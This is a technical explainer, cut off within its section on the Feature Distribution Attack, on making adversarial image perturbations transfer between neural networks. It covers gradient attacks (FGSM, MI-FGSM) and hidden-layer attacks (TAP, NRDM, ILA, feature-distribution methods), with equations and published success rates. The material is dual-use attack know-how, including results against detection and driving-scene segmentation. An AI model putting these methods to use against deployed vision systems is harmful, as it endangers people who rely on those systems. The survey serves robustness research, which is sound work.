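# Attacking hidden neurons to make adversarial examples transfer between neural networks

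## Adversarial examples, transfer and hidden neurons

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered very slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. People would still give the altered image its original label, and often cannot see the change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. In one set of randomly chosen pictures, AlexNet labelled every altered version "ostrich".

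The same paper reported that many of the altered images also fooled networks that were not used to make them, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on entirely separate images. Researchers call this transfer. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial examples using a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each, then tested them on a network with layers of 100 units. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of them. It made no errors on images with random noise of larger average size, so fragility to noise in general cannot explain the result.

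Transfer matters for security because it lets an attacker fool a network they cannot inspect. The attacker builds the example on a surrogate model, whose weights and gradients are visible, and then tries it on a victim model, whose weights are hidden. Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with a targeted attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer formally, where $x'$ is the altered image, $y$ is the true label, and $f_s$ and $f_v$ are the labels that the surrogate and victim output. Untargeted transfer means that $f_v(x') \neq y$, given that $f_s(x') \neq y$. Targeted transfer requires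 both networks to output the chosen label $y^t$, which is much harder. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), untargeted examples transfer easily between deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but targeted examples tend not to make the victim output the chosen label.

The perturbation limit, written $\epsilon$, is the most that any single pixel value may change on the usual scale of 0 to 255:

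$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \leq \epsilon$$

A limit of 16 is common. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tried limits from 2 to 128 and kept their later experiments at 16 or below, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

Papers measure transfer in different ways, so two papers can report different numbers for the same attack. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies. The fooling rate is usually the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct, but Gu and colleagues use the term for the share of surrogate-fooling examples that also fool the victim.

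### Attacks on the output label

Standard attacks work from the surrogate's final class scores. They keep the network's weights fixed and change the image to increase the training loss $J(x, y)$. This loss is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the true label, so increasing it lowers that probability.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

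$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network. FGSM keeps only the sign of each number and moves the pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction.

FGSM came out of an argument about high dimensions. Suppose a unit multiplies $n$ inputs, such as pixels, by $n$ weights of average size $m$ and adds up the products. If every input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to explain adversarial examples in general. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural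 Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear in the region around an image. It found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which is evidence against the explanation, though FGSM remains in use because it works.

Kurakin and colleagues turned the single step into many small ones. Their version, now known as I-FGSM, recomputes the gradient after each step:

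$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_t, y))\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping function keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and between 0 and 255.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, then added a memory of earlier gradients. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$:

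$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x'_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x'_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x'_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous direction carries over to the next step, and with $\mu = 0$ the attack is the same as I-FGSM. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts the gradients on the same scale, since their raw sizes vary considerably between iterations. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen label and steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. MI-FGSM won both the untargeted and targeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017.

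These update rules work with any loss $J$ whose gradient with respect to the pixels can be computed through the surrogate. Most attacks on hidden neurons therefore keep MI-FGSM, or a close variant, as the optimiser and change only the loss.

### The gap between surrogate and victim

Output-label attacks almost always succeed on the network they start from, but much less often on other networks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) benchmarked more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. The surrogate was ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and untargeted attacks ran for ten steps on 1,000 images with a perturbation limit of 16. The success rates below are for ResNet-50 itself, another convolutional network (VGG-16), and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and has a quite different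 architecture.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |

The two attacks have the same success rate on the surrogate, at or near 100%. On the vision transformer, MI-FGSM succeeds about twice as often as the other attack, but it still fails on six out of seven images. An attacker who tested only on the surrogate couldn't tell which attack transfers better.

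Optimizing an adversarial example further against the surrogate can even make it transfer less well. In 2017, Dong and colleagues tested attacks with Inception v3 as the surrogate and its successor, Inception v4, as the victim. Single-step FGSM fooled the surrogate 72.3% of the time and the victim 28.2%. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate 100% of the time but the victim only 22.8%. MI-FGSM also reached 100% on the surrogate, and fooled the victim 48.8% of the time.

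The usual explanation for poor transfer is that the adversarial example overfits the surrogate. A network's decision boundary is the set of images at which its top label switches from one class to another. Dong and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar boundaries around any given image, but that these boundaries differ in detail. I-FGSM greedily increases the surrogate's loss at every step, so it ends at a point that fits the details of the surrogate's boundary but not those of other networks. Momentum carries the search past some of these poor local maxima. In *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) extended the explanation to the inside of the network, proposing that the example may overfit the surrogate's particular architecture and feature representation.

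The numbers fit this explanation but don't prove it. Part of the gap may come from the size of the perturbations. FGSM moves practically every pixel by the full limit. Under I-FGSM, a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth and can finish close to where it began, so the victim model may receive a weaker perturbation. Momentum would reduce this weakening too, and success rates alone don't separate the two causes.

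### Hidden layers, channels and two meanings of "neuron"

A network labels an image in stages called layers. The layers between the pixels and the final class scores are the hidden layers, and the numbers they output are called activations. In a convolutional layer, small grids of weights called filters slide across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the products. The sums from one filter, laid out by position, form a feature map, also called a channel.

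Take a grey image of five by five pixels in which the three left-hand columns have the value 50 and the two right-hand columns 150, so that a vertical edge runs down the picture. Let the layer have two filters of three by three weights:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Filter $A$ responds to vertical edges. Each filter fits into the image at nine positions, three across and three down. Where $A$ lies wholly on the dark side, its positive and negative products cancel and the sum is 0. Where it straddles the edge, the sum is $3 \times (150 - 50) = 300$. Filter $B$ responds to horizontal edges, finds none, and gives 0 everywhere. The feature maps are:

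$$\text{map } A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 300 & 300 \\ 0 & 300 & 300 \\ 0 & 300 & 300 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{map } B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Some papers would count eighteen neurons in this layer, one for each entry of each feature map. Others would count two, one for each channel. The choice matters for any claim about attacking "a neuron", because attacking one entry disturbs the response to a pattern at one place in the image, whereas attacking a channel disturbs the response to that pattern wherever it occurs.

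A single neuron is a convenient target for an attack, but it need not correspond to a concept, such as an edge in this toy layer or a wheel or an ear deeper in a real network. Szegedy and colleagues gave evidence for this in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, and then those that most strongly activated a random weighted mixture of units. Both collections had visible themes, and the themes for mixtures looked as meaningful as those for single units. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

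### Taking the loss from a hidden layer

A feature-level attack swaps the cross-entropy for a quantity that it reads off a hidden layer of the surrogate. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the activations of the chosen layer, the simplest choice is the squared distance between the activations before and after the change:

$$L(x') = \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The attack increases $L$ with the same kind of sign steps and the same limit on each pixel. This loss doesn't use a label. *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018), which maximises a distance of this kind, describes this as an advantage because the attack then also works on systems built for tasks other than classification.

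The attack still changes only the image. At each step the attacker runs the current image through the surrogate as far as the chosen layer, computes the loss from the activations there, and sends the gradient back to the pixels. The victim then receives an ordinary picture. (Adding a perturbation straight to the activations is a different kind of experiment, and needs access to the inside of the network under attack.)

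Suppose the attacker wants to raise the top-left entry of map $A$ in the toy layer, which is 0 because that corner of the image is flat grey. The gradient of this entry with respect to the nine pixels beneath it is filter $A$. One sign step with a limit of 16 darkens the left column of those pixels from 50 to 34, brightens the right column from 50 to 66 and leaves the middle column unchanged. The entry rises to $3 \times (66 - 34) = 96$, almost a third of the response to the real edge, because the small changes to six pixels add up, as in the linear argument for FGSM.

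The effect can be much larger in deeper layers. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) points out that the size of a disturbance in a hidden feature map has no fixed relation to how visible the change is in the image. An attacker may be able to enlarge the disturbance a good deal without visibly changing the image.

The case for better transfer rests on the hypothesis that other networks use some of the same features as the surrogate. If the victim also responds to vertical edges, the altered corner should disturb it too, even if it combines edges into class scores differently. The hypothesis appears in several early papers. Inkawhich (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, took the success of a hidden-layer attack to indicate that well-trained networks have similar "highly-abstract representations".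 *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* places the "common ground" between architectures in the middle layers.

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* argues that adversarial examples could not transfer if networks learned distinct and robust features, so transfer suggests some overlap in what they learn. Transfer alone does not show which layers hold the common features or whether individual neurons match. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer differently. They thought that networks trained on the same task resemble a common linear classifier. They built adversarial digits on a maxout network, a type of deep network, and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Agreement dropped to 54.3% when a strongly non-linear type of network replaced the linear classifier. These results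 are evidence that models can behave similarly from input to output, which does not require their hidden neurons to match.

The evidence that attacking hidden neurons improves transfer is stronger than the evidence that shared features explain it. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* reports that pushing hidden feature maps away from their original values improves attacks on both the surrogate and unseen networks, and *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) sums up the early work as showing that a larger disturbance in the middle layers generally goes with higher transfer. Shared features would produce both results, but so would a hidden-layer loss that merely kept the optimiser from fitting the surrogate's last layers too closely, whatever features the victim has. Inkawhich inferred shared features from successful transfer, but it would be circular to then explain the transfer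 by those features. A proper test needs to measure whether an image that disturbs a given neuron in the surrogate also disturbs a corresponding neuron in the victim.

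## Distorting every neuron in a hidden layer

Researchers have attacked hidden layers since at least 2015, for example by making one image's activations resemble another's. From 2018 to 2020, several groups tried to improve transfer by disturbing a whole hidden layer, mostly treating all its neurons alike. A neuron here is one entry of a feature map. Most of these papers report the victim model's accuracy on the altered images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

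### TAP: distance across many layers

TAP, the attack in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), keeps the cross-entropy $J$ and adds two terms:

$$L(x') = J(x', y) + \lambda \sum_d \lVert T(\phi_d(x')) - T(\phi_d(x)) \rVert_2 + \eta \sum_i \left| \left(w * (x' - x)\right)_i \right|$$

The middle term sums the feature distances over the layers $d$, after scaling each layer's activations to between 0 and 1. The function $T$ takes the square root of each activation's size and keeps its sign, so that a few large activations don't dominate. For example, a change from 0.81 to 1 is 19 times as large as a change from 0 to 0.01, but after the square root both changes are 0.1.

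The last term favours smooth perturbations. The filter $w$ averages each three-by-three patch of the perturbation. If all nine pixels rise by 16, the average is 16. If they alternate between +16 and −16 like a chessboard, the average has a magnitude below 2. The reasoning is that convolutional filters smooth away fine noise layer by layer, so the noise has little effect on the class scores.

The main experiment used 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition, a perturbation limit of 16 and five steps. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the victims' accuracy was:

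| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v4 | ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| I-FGSM | 66.0% | 67.7% | 76.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 45.9% | 47.3% | 61.8% |
| TAP | 29.4% | 22.1% | 46.9% |

Adding only the layer distances to I-FGSM greatly lowered accuracy on ordinary networks, but only slightly on adversarially trained ones (those trained on adversarial examples to resist them). Adding only the smoothing term strengthened the attack on all four adversarially trained networks and gave mixed results on the ordinary ones.

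The paper attributes the gain to vanishing gradients rather than shared features. In a deep network, the gradient of the cross-entropy can shrink almost to nothing by the time it reaches the pixels, while the gradient of a hidden-layer loss passes through fewer layers. This can't be the whole explanation, since a sign step discards the gradient's size. But it fits the finding that TAP gained nothing overall with VGG-16 as the surrogate, a network with fewer layers and gradients several orders of magnitude larger. I-FGSM on VGG-16 left Inception v4 with 24.5% accuracy, and TAP left it with 28.1%. If TAP worked mainly by disturbing features that networks share, it is hard to see why VGG-16 would be an exception.

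The paper also plotted the activations of a victim model, Inception v4, just before the class scores, in three dimensions. Examples built with TAP on Inception v3 were further from the clean images than examples built with FGSM or I-FGSM. This is weak evidence about shared neurons, because an image can hardly change the victim's label without changing the activations in that layer.

### NRDM: distance in one layer, without labels

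The Neural Representation Distortion Method (NRDM), from *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, maximizes the distance between the clean and altered activations, $\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_2$, instead of the cross-entropy. It measures this distance in a single layer, the last convolution in the third block of VGG-16. At the clean image, the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the attack has no slope to follow. NRDM therefore adds random noise before taking up to 100 sign steps. Using several layers at once required more computation without notably improving the attack.

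The idea for NRDM came from observing that as I-FGSM ran for more steps, its examples produced a smaller feature distance and transferred less well. MI-FGSM kept the distance high, and NRDM increases it directly.

On the NIPS 2017 images with a limit of 16, NRDM reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 5.1%, while MI-FGSM reduced it to 16.9% using the same surrogate. NRDM reduced ResNet-152's accuracy to 15.6%, compared with 24.9% for MI-FGSM. NRDM was less effective than MI-FGSM against two of the three adversarially trained ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 87.62% to 86.99%.

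The paper also tried NRDM on two tasks other than classification, again building the examples on VGG-16, a classifier:

- SegNet-Basic assigns a class to every pixel of a driving scene. Its pixel accuracy fell from 79.70% to 52.48% at a limit of 8, and to 32.59% at a limit of 16.
- RetinaNet finds and names the objects in a photograph. Its mean average precision, which scores both the boxes it draws and the names it gives, fell from 53.78% to 22.75% and then 5.16%.

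Compressing the images as JPEGs barely protected either system. A stronger filter that removes fine grain raised RetinaNet's score under attack only from 5.16% to 9.56% and lowered its score on clean images to 42.79%.

The paper predicts this because networks trained on large photograph collections learn general-purpose features, and engineers often build segmentation and detection systems on top of such networks. The drops are large, but the paper tested no other attack on these two tasks. An attacker could also feed RetinaNet an adversarial example built against VGG-16's class scores. Without that comparison, the results show that NRDM transfers across tasks, but not that the hidden-layer loss is the reason.

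The classification comparisons also depend on the set-up. I-FGSM on VGG-16 reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 24.2% in the TAP experiments but only to 69.4% in the NRDM experiments, with the same limit and apparently the same images. An attack can therefore look much better when compared with the NRDM baseline than with the TAP baseline.

The two papers also disagree about VGG-16. TAP gained nothing from it, whereas the NRDM paper recommends it because Inception and ResNet did not allow enough distortion within the limit. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) later retested NRDM, and its results match the TAP pattern. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the victim, NRDM succeeded 60.3% of the time and MI-FGSM 41.6%. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the victim, NRDM succeeded 73.6% of the time and MI-FGSM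 80.3%. The number of steps may explain part of the reversal. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which followed the same settings, used ten steps of size 1.6. The NRDM paper used up to 100 steps of size 16 and found that the attack kept improving as it ran.

### ILA: pushing further in a known direction

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) of Huang and colleagues starts from an adversarial example that already exists. Random noise can disturb a layer a good deal without fooling the network, so the direction of the disturbance matters as well as its size. An ordinary attack has already found a direction that works on the surrogate and transfers to some extent. ILA uses it as a guide:

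1. Run an ordinary attack, such as ten steps of I-FGSM, to get an adversarial example $x'$.
2. Choose a hidden layer and record how the attack moved it: $\Delta' = \phi(x') - \phi(x)$.
3. Go back to the clean image and build a new example $x''$. At each step, compute its own feature change, $\Delta'' = \phi(x'') - \phi(x)$.
4. Take a sign step that moves $\Delta''$ further along $\Delta'$, clip the image to the perturbation limit, and repeat.

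The version in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) does this by maximising the dot product of the two changes, which the paper calls the projection loss:

$$L(x'') = \Delta'' \cdot \Delta'$$

Since $\Delta'$ is fixed, this is the same as maximising the component of $\Delta''$ along the guide. Unlike NRDM's distance, the dot product generally has a nonzero gradient at the clean image, so ILA needs no random first step.

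The projection loss allows a change to drift from the guide if the change is large enough. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the guide is $(1, 0)$. A change of $(2, 0)$ follows the guide exactly and has a projection of 2. A change of $(5, 5)$ is 45 degrees away from the guide but has a projection of 5, so its projection loss is higher. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* that this drift can weaken the attack, and they replaced the two stages with one.

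A flexible version of the loss separates size from direction:

$$L(x'') = \alpha \cdot \frac{\lVert \Delta'' \rVert_2}{\lVert \Delta' \rVert_2} + \frac{\Delta''}{\lVert \Delta'' \rVert_2} \cdot \frac{\Delta'}{\lVert \Delta' \rVert_2}$$

The second term is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to size. In the example, $(2, 0)$ scores higher at $\alpha = 0.05$, by 1.10 to 1.06, but the larger change scores much higher at $\alpha = 3$. Tuning $\alpha$ for each victim lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point more than the projection loss did.

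Huang and colleagues tested the flexible loss on CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 4. They compared 20 steps of I-FGSM with ten steps of I-FGSM followed by ten of ILA, so both attacks had the same number of steps. The surrogate was ResNet-18, and they ran ILA separately on seven of its layers:

| Layer attacked | ResNet-18 (surrogate) | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12.3% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
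| First normalisation | 12.6% | 38.5% | 46.0% |
| Block 1 | 15.4% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Block 2 | 12.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Block 3 | 7.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| Block 4 | 5.5% | 43.2% | 57.0% |
| Final linear layer | 6.0% | 44.9% | 58.0% |
| None (I-FGSM only) | 3.3% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

ILA improved transfer at every layer but slightly weakened the attack on the surrogate. Transfer depended heavily on the choice of layer, and GoogLeNet's accuracy on the adversarial examples was 21 percentage points higher when ILA targeted block 4 instead of block 3.

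The stronger starting attack didn't always produce the stronger result once ILA was added. MI-FGSM alone reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 45.1%, compared with 58.6% for I-FGSM. With ILA, I-FGSM reduced it to 36.1% and MI-FGSM to 37.8%.

### Choosing the layer from the surrogate alone

An attacker can't make a table like this for a victim they cannot test. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that needs only the surrogate. Run ILA once for each candidate layer. For each resulting example, go through all the layers $l$ of the surrogate and compute how much larger the disturbance is than in the starting example:

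$$f(l) = \frac{\lVert \phi_l(x'') - \phi_l(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert \phi_l(x') - \phi_l(x) \rVert_2}$$

A plot of this ratio against depth usually peaks at the layer that ILA attacked. The rule is to attack the deepest layer that still produces a peak. In ResNet-18 this is block 3, which also has the best result in the table. Huang and colleagues reasoned that a peak means the attack can change the layer's activations a lot, and that a deep layer leaves fewer later layers to dampen the change.

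The 2019 paper compared the layer selected by the rule with the layer that worked best on the victims. They were the same for ResNet-18 and mostly close for the other surrogates. For GoogLeNet, the rule selected a late layer, although an early one transferred about one percentage point better. These tests probably overstate how well the rule works, since the researchers developed it by comparing peaks with transfer on the same four networks.

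The same paper tried ILA on ImageNet, using TAP as the starting attack and Inception v3 as the surrogate. Inception v4's accuracy fell from 21.5% under TAP alone to 16.3% with ILA added. The researchers wrote their own version of TAP because its code was not available. They report the result for the best layer.

### Fitting a linear map from features to loss

ILA uses only the final result of the starting attack. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) uses every step along the way. At each step $t$ it records the feature change $h_t - h_0$ and the surrogate's cross-entropy $l_t$, then looks for weights $w$ that predict the loss from the change:

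$$\min_w \sum_{t=0}^{p} \left( w^\top (h_t - h_0) - l_t \right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The attack then builds a new image whose feature change has the largest possible dot product with $w$. Here $w$ replaces ILA's guide, and the method is the same as ILA if it uses only the final step.

A layer has far more neurons than the attack has steps, so the data can be fitted by many different choices of the weights $w$. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w$ points in the direction of $\sum_t l_t (h_t - h_0)$, the sum of the recorded changes weighted by the loss at each step. On CIFAR-100, this sum had an average success rate of 79.38%, compared with 79.55% for the best fitted map and 77.49% for ILA. Most of the gain over ILA therefore came from combining directions from several steps, and fitting the regression closely added very little.

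The ImageNet experiment used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten victims, 5,000 images and a limit of about 8. Average success rates were:

| Starting attack | On its own | With ILA | With the 2020 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.25% | 56.45% | 60.42% |
| MI-FGSM | 34.85% | 54.36% | 57.54% |
| TAP | 42.88% | 62.93% | 64.21% |

ILA added 20 percentage points even to TAP, which already enlarges feature distances. The two methods scored nearly the same when they started from I-FGSM with a limit of about 26, at 94.89% and 95.08%.

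Both methods worked better when the starting attack ran for 10 steps rather than 100, although I-FGSM on its own transferred better with more steps. The paper's explanation is that the earlier directions overfit the surrogate less. The paper's adversarial examples also disturbed the chosen layer more than ILA's did, while raising the surrogate's cross-entropy slightly less. This fits the idea that a large disturbance in the middle of the network matters more for transfer than a high loss at the end.

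### Why middle layers worked best

The evidence for attacking middle layers comes mainly from ILA and its follow-up. TAP used most layers at once, and the NRDM paper chose its layer but didn't report comparing depths. The ILA follow-up, published in 2020, tried 13 layers of VGG-19 and a range of blocks in ResNet-50, and found that both methods did best at the same depth. Zhang and colleagues later found that their own attack also did better at middle layers.

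Huang and colleagues at first explained this by shared features. Networks learn similar simple features in their early layers and diverge as the features become more complex, so the best layer to attack is the last one before they diverge. If sharing were all that mattered, the earliest layers would be the best to attack, so the explanation also needs the damping argument.

Huang and colleagues tested this indirectly by attacking each of 256 channels in one layer of ResNet-18 separately. Examples that targeted channels whose activations varied more across the dataset transferred better to GoogLeNet. They thought these channels carry more of the information that networks share, but they never measured GoogLeNet's channels. The examples may instead have transferred better because a channel that varies a lot is easier to change by a large amount.

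The 2019 paper explained this differently, by the direction of the guide and the shape of the decision boundary. I-FGSM's guide only approximates the direction that would fool the most networks. The researchers estimated that ideal direction with a perturbation that fooled all four of their networks, and found that the angle between it and I-FGSM's guide shrank with depth, which favours later layers. When they used this perturbation as ILA's guide instead, transfer improved most in the early layers, where I-FGSM's guide had been worst. Transfer was bound to improve somewhat because the new guide had already fooled the victims, so the difference between early and late layers is better evidence than the improvement itself.

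ILA also treats the decision boundary as flat, since it pushes in one fixed direction. The surrogate's boundary is flatter when viewed from a later layer, because fewer non-linear steps remain before the class scores, and at the final layer it is exactly flat. The boundary shared by most networks need not be flat there, so the researchers proposed that ILA fits the surrogate too closely. To test this, they added three linear layers near the end of ResNet-18, with or without non-linear activations between them. As they had predicted, ILA's performance fell less steeply in the late layers of the version with activations.

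These tests help explain why transfer collapses near the output, but they don't explain the whole pattern. Both factors that favour deeper layers should make transfer improve steadily up to the best layer, but in the ResNet-18 table it gets worse from the first convolution to block 1 before it improves.

### Neurons that count against the correct class

An attacker wants to weaken the neurons in a middle layer that raise the score of the correct class and strengthen those that lower it. Zhang and colleagues object that NRDM does not distinguish between the two, so it can destroy features that would have helped the attack.

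Suppose a layer has two neurons, P and N. The score of the correct class is P minus N, and the network gives a wrong label when the score falls below 0. On the clean image, P is 5 and N is 3, so the score is 2. The attacker can move each neuron by 2 in either direction. The table also shows ILA's projection loss for a starting attack that moved the layer in the direction $(-1, +1)$.

| Change to P | Change to N | Squared distance | Score of correct class | ILA projection loss |
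|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 | +2 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| +2 | −2 | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| +2 | +2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

NRDM's distance is the same in all four cases, but only one of them fools the network, and another makes it more confident in the correct label. NRDM still works in practice, presumably because most large moves away from a real image's activations weaken the evidence for the correct class. Wang, Guo and colleagues add that distorting every neuron puts effort into changing features specific to the surrogate, which has no effect on the victim.

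Enlarging a layer-wide distance disturbs some neurons more than others because the distance squares each change. Moving one neuron by 10 adds as much as moving a hundred neurons by 1. *NAT* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in generators, which are networks trained to produce perturbations that enlarge a layer's distance. The generators mostly disrupted a few neurons with similar roles and left the rest nearly unchanged.

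The objection about signs applies less to TAP and ILA. TAP's cross-entropy term still pushes down the correct class's score, and ILA's guide comes from an attack on the output label, so it tends to point in the right direction, as in the example. But ILA's guide weights each neuron by how far the starting attack moved it, which may be very different from how much that neuron affects the class score.

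## Steering hidden activations towards a chosen class

Distorting a whole hidden layer can make a victim model misclassify an image, but it doesn't control which wrong label the model gives. An ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong labels for any image, so if errors were spread evenly across them, an attack that always caused an error would produce a chosen label only about 0.1% of the time.

Targeted success is also better evidence of shared features than untargeted success. A victim may misclassify a damaged picture of a dog simply because the damage hides the dog. For the victim to classify the picture as a plane, the change that moves it towards planes in the surrogate must do the same in the victim. The two networks must then respond to some of the same patterns and connect them with the same class, though not necessarily through matching neurons.

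### Pulling a layer towards one image

In 2019, Inkawhich proposed the Activation Attack, which takes an image $x_t$ of the chosen class and pulls the surrogate's activations towards those of $x_t$ by minimising

$$L(x') = \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x_t) \rVert_2$$

The attack takes ten sign steps with momentum. To find $x_t$, it keeps a small library of images from each class and picks the image whose activations are furthest from those of the starting image.

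The table compares this method with the targeted version of MI-FGSM, using ResNet-50 as the victim and a perturbation limit of about 18. "Error" means the victim outputs any wrong label, and "targeted" means it outputs the chosen one.

| Surrogate and dataset | MI-FGSM: error | MI-FGSM: targeted | Activation Attack: error | Activation Attack: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 75.1% |
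| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 76.2% | 37.7% | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 47.8% | 2.3% | 80.6% | 2.6% |

These results are for the best layer in each surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the same layers of a surrogate worked well against every victim Inkawhich tried, so an attacker could find a good layer by testing on a second network of their own.

On ImageNet, the attack caused far more errors than MI-FGSM but hardly ever produced the chosen label, partly because matching the activations of one image was usually not enough to enter its class even in the surrogate, the network under direct attack. When the surrogate assigned an image to the chosen class, the victim also gave it that label 8.6% of the time. Since the victim gave the chosen label to only 2.6% of all images, the surrogate can have assigned it to at most 30% of them (2.57 divided by 8.63).

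Inkawhich found that no layer of the ImageNet network separated the classes well, so a step towards one image of a class may not lead to a large region of that class. He suggested aiming for the centre of several images instead.

### Climbing towards the features of a class

A single target image is a poor guide because much of what activates a layer has nothing to do with the class. Suppose one neuron responds to wings and another to blue sky. Their activations are 0 and 8 for the starting image, and 9 and 1 for the target image, a plane on a grey runway. The Activation Attack pushes the sky neuron down by 7 almost as hard as it pushes the wing neuron up by 9. But planes appear against many backgrounds, so lowering the sky neuron does little to make the image look like a plane.

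Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, replaced the target image with a model of the whole class. Because this model is trained on many images, it can learn to ignore background such as the sky behind a plane. They kept the surrogate's weights fixed and trained a small classifier on the activations of one layer. It outputs $p(c \mid \phi_l(x))$, the estimated probability that the activations at layer $l$ come from an image of class $c$. Each layer and class needs its own classifier, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons.

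The Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) changes the image to raise this probability for the chosen class $y^t$. The best version also pushes the activations away from where they started:

$$L(x') = p(y^t \mid \phi_l(x')) + \eta \, \frac{\lVert \phi_l(x') - \phi_l(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert \phi_l(x) \rVert_2}$$

Another version lowers the probability of the original class $y$ instead, with $\lambda = 0.8$:

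$$L(x') = \lambda \, p(y^t \mid \phi_l(x')) - (1 - \lambda) \, p(y \mid \phi_l(x'))$$

The researchers set $\eta$ to $10^{-6}$. The distance term presumably matters mostly when the probability is close to 1, because the probability's gradient is then almost zero and the distance term determines the direction.

They tested the attack on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a limit of 16 and a random target for each image. Targeted success rates were:

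| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| FDA, class probability only | 18.1% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| FDA, lowering the original class | 23.4% | 21.7% | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| FDA, adding distance | 30.9% | 29.0% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

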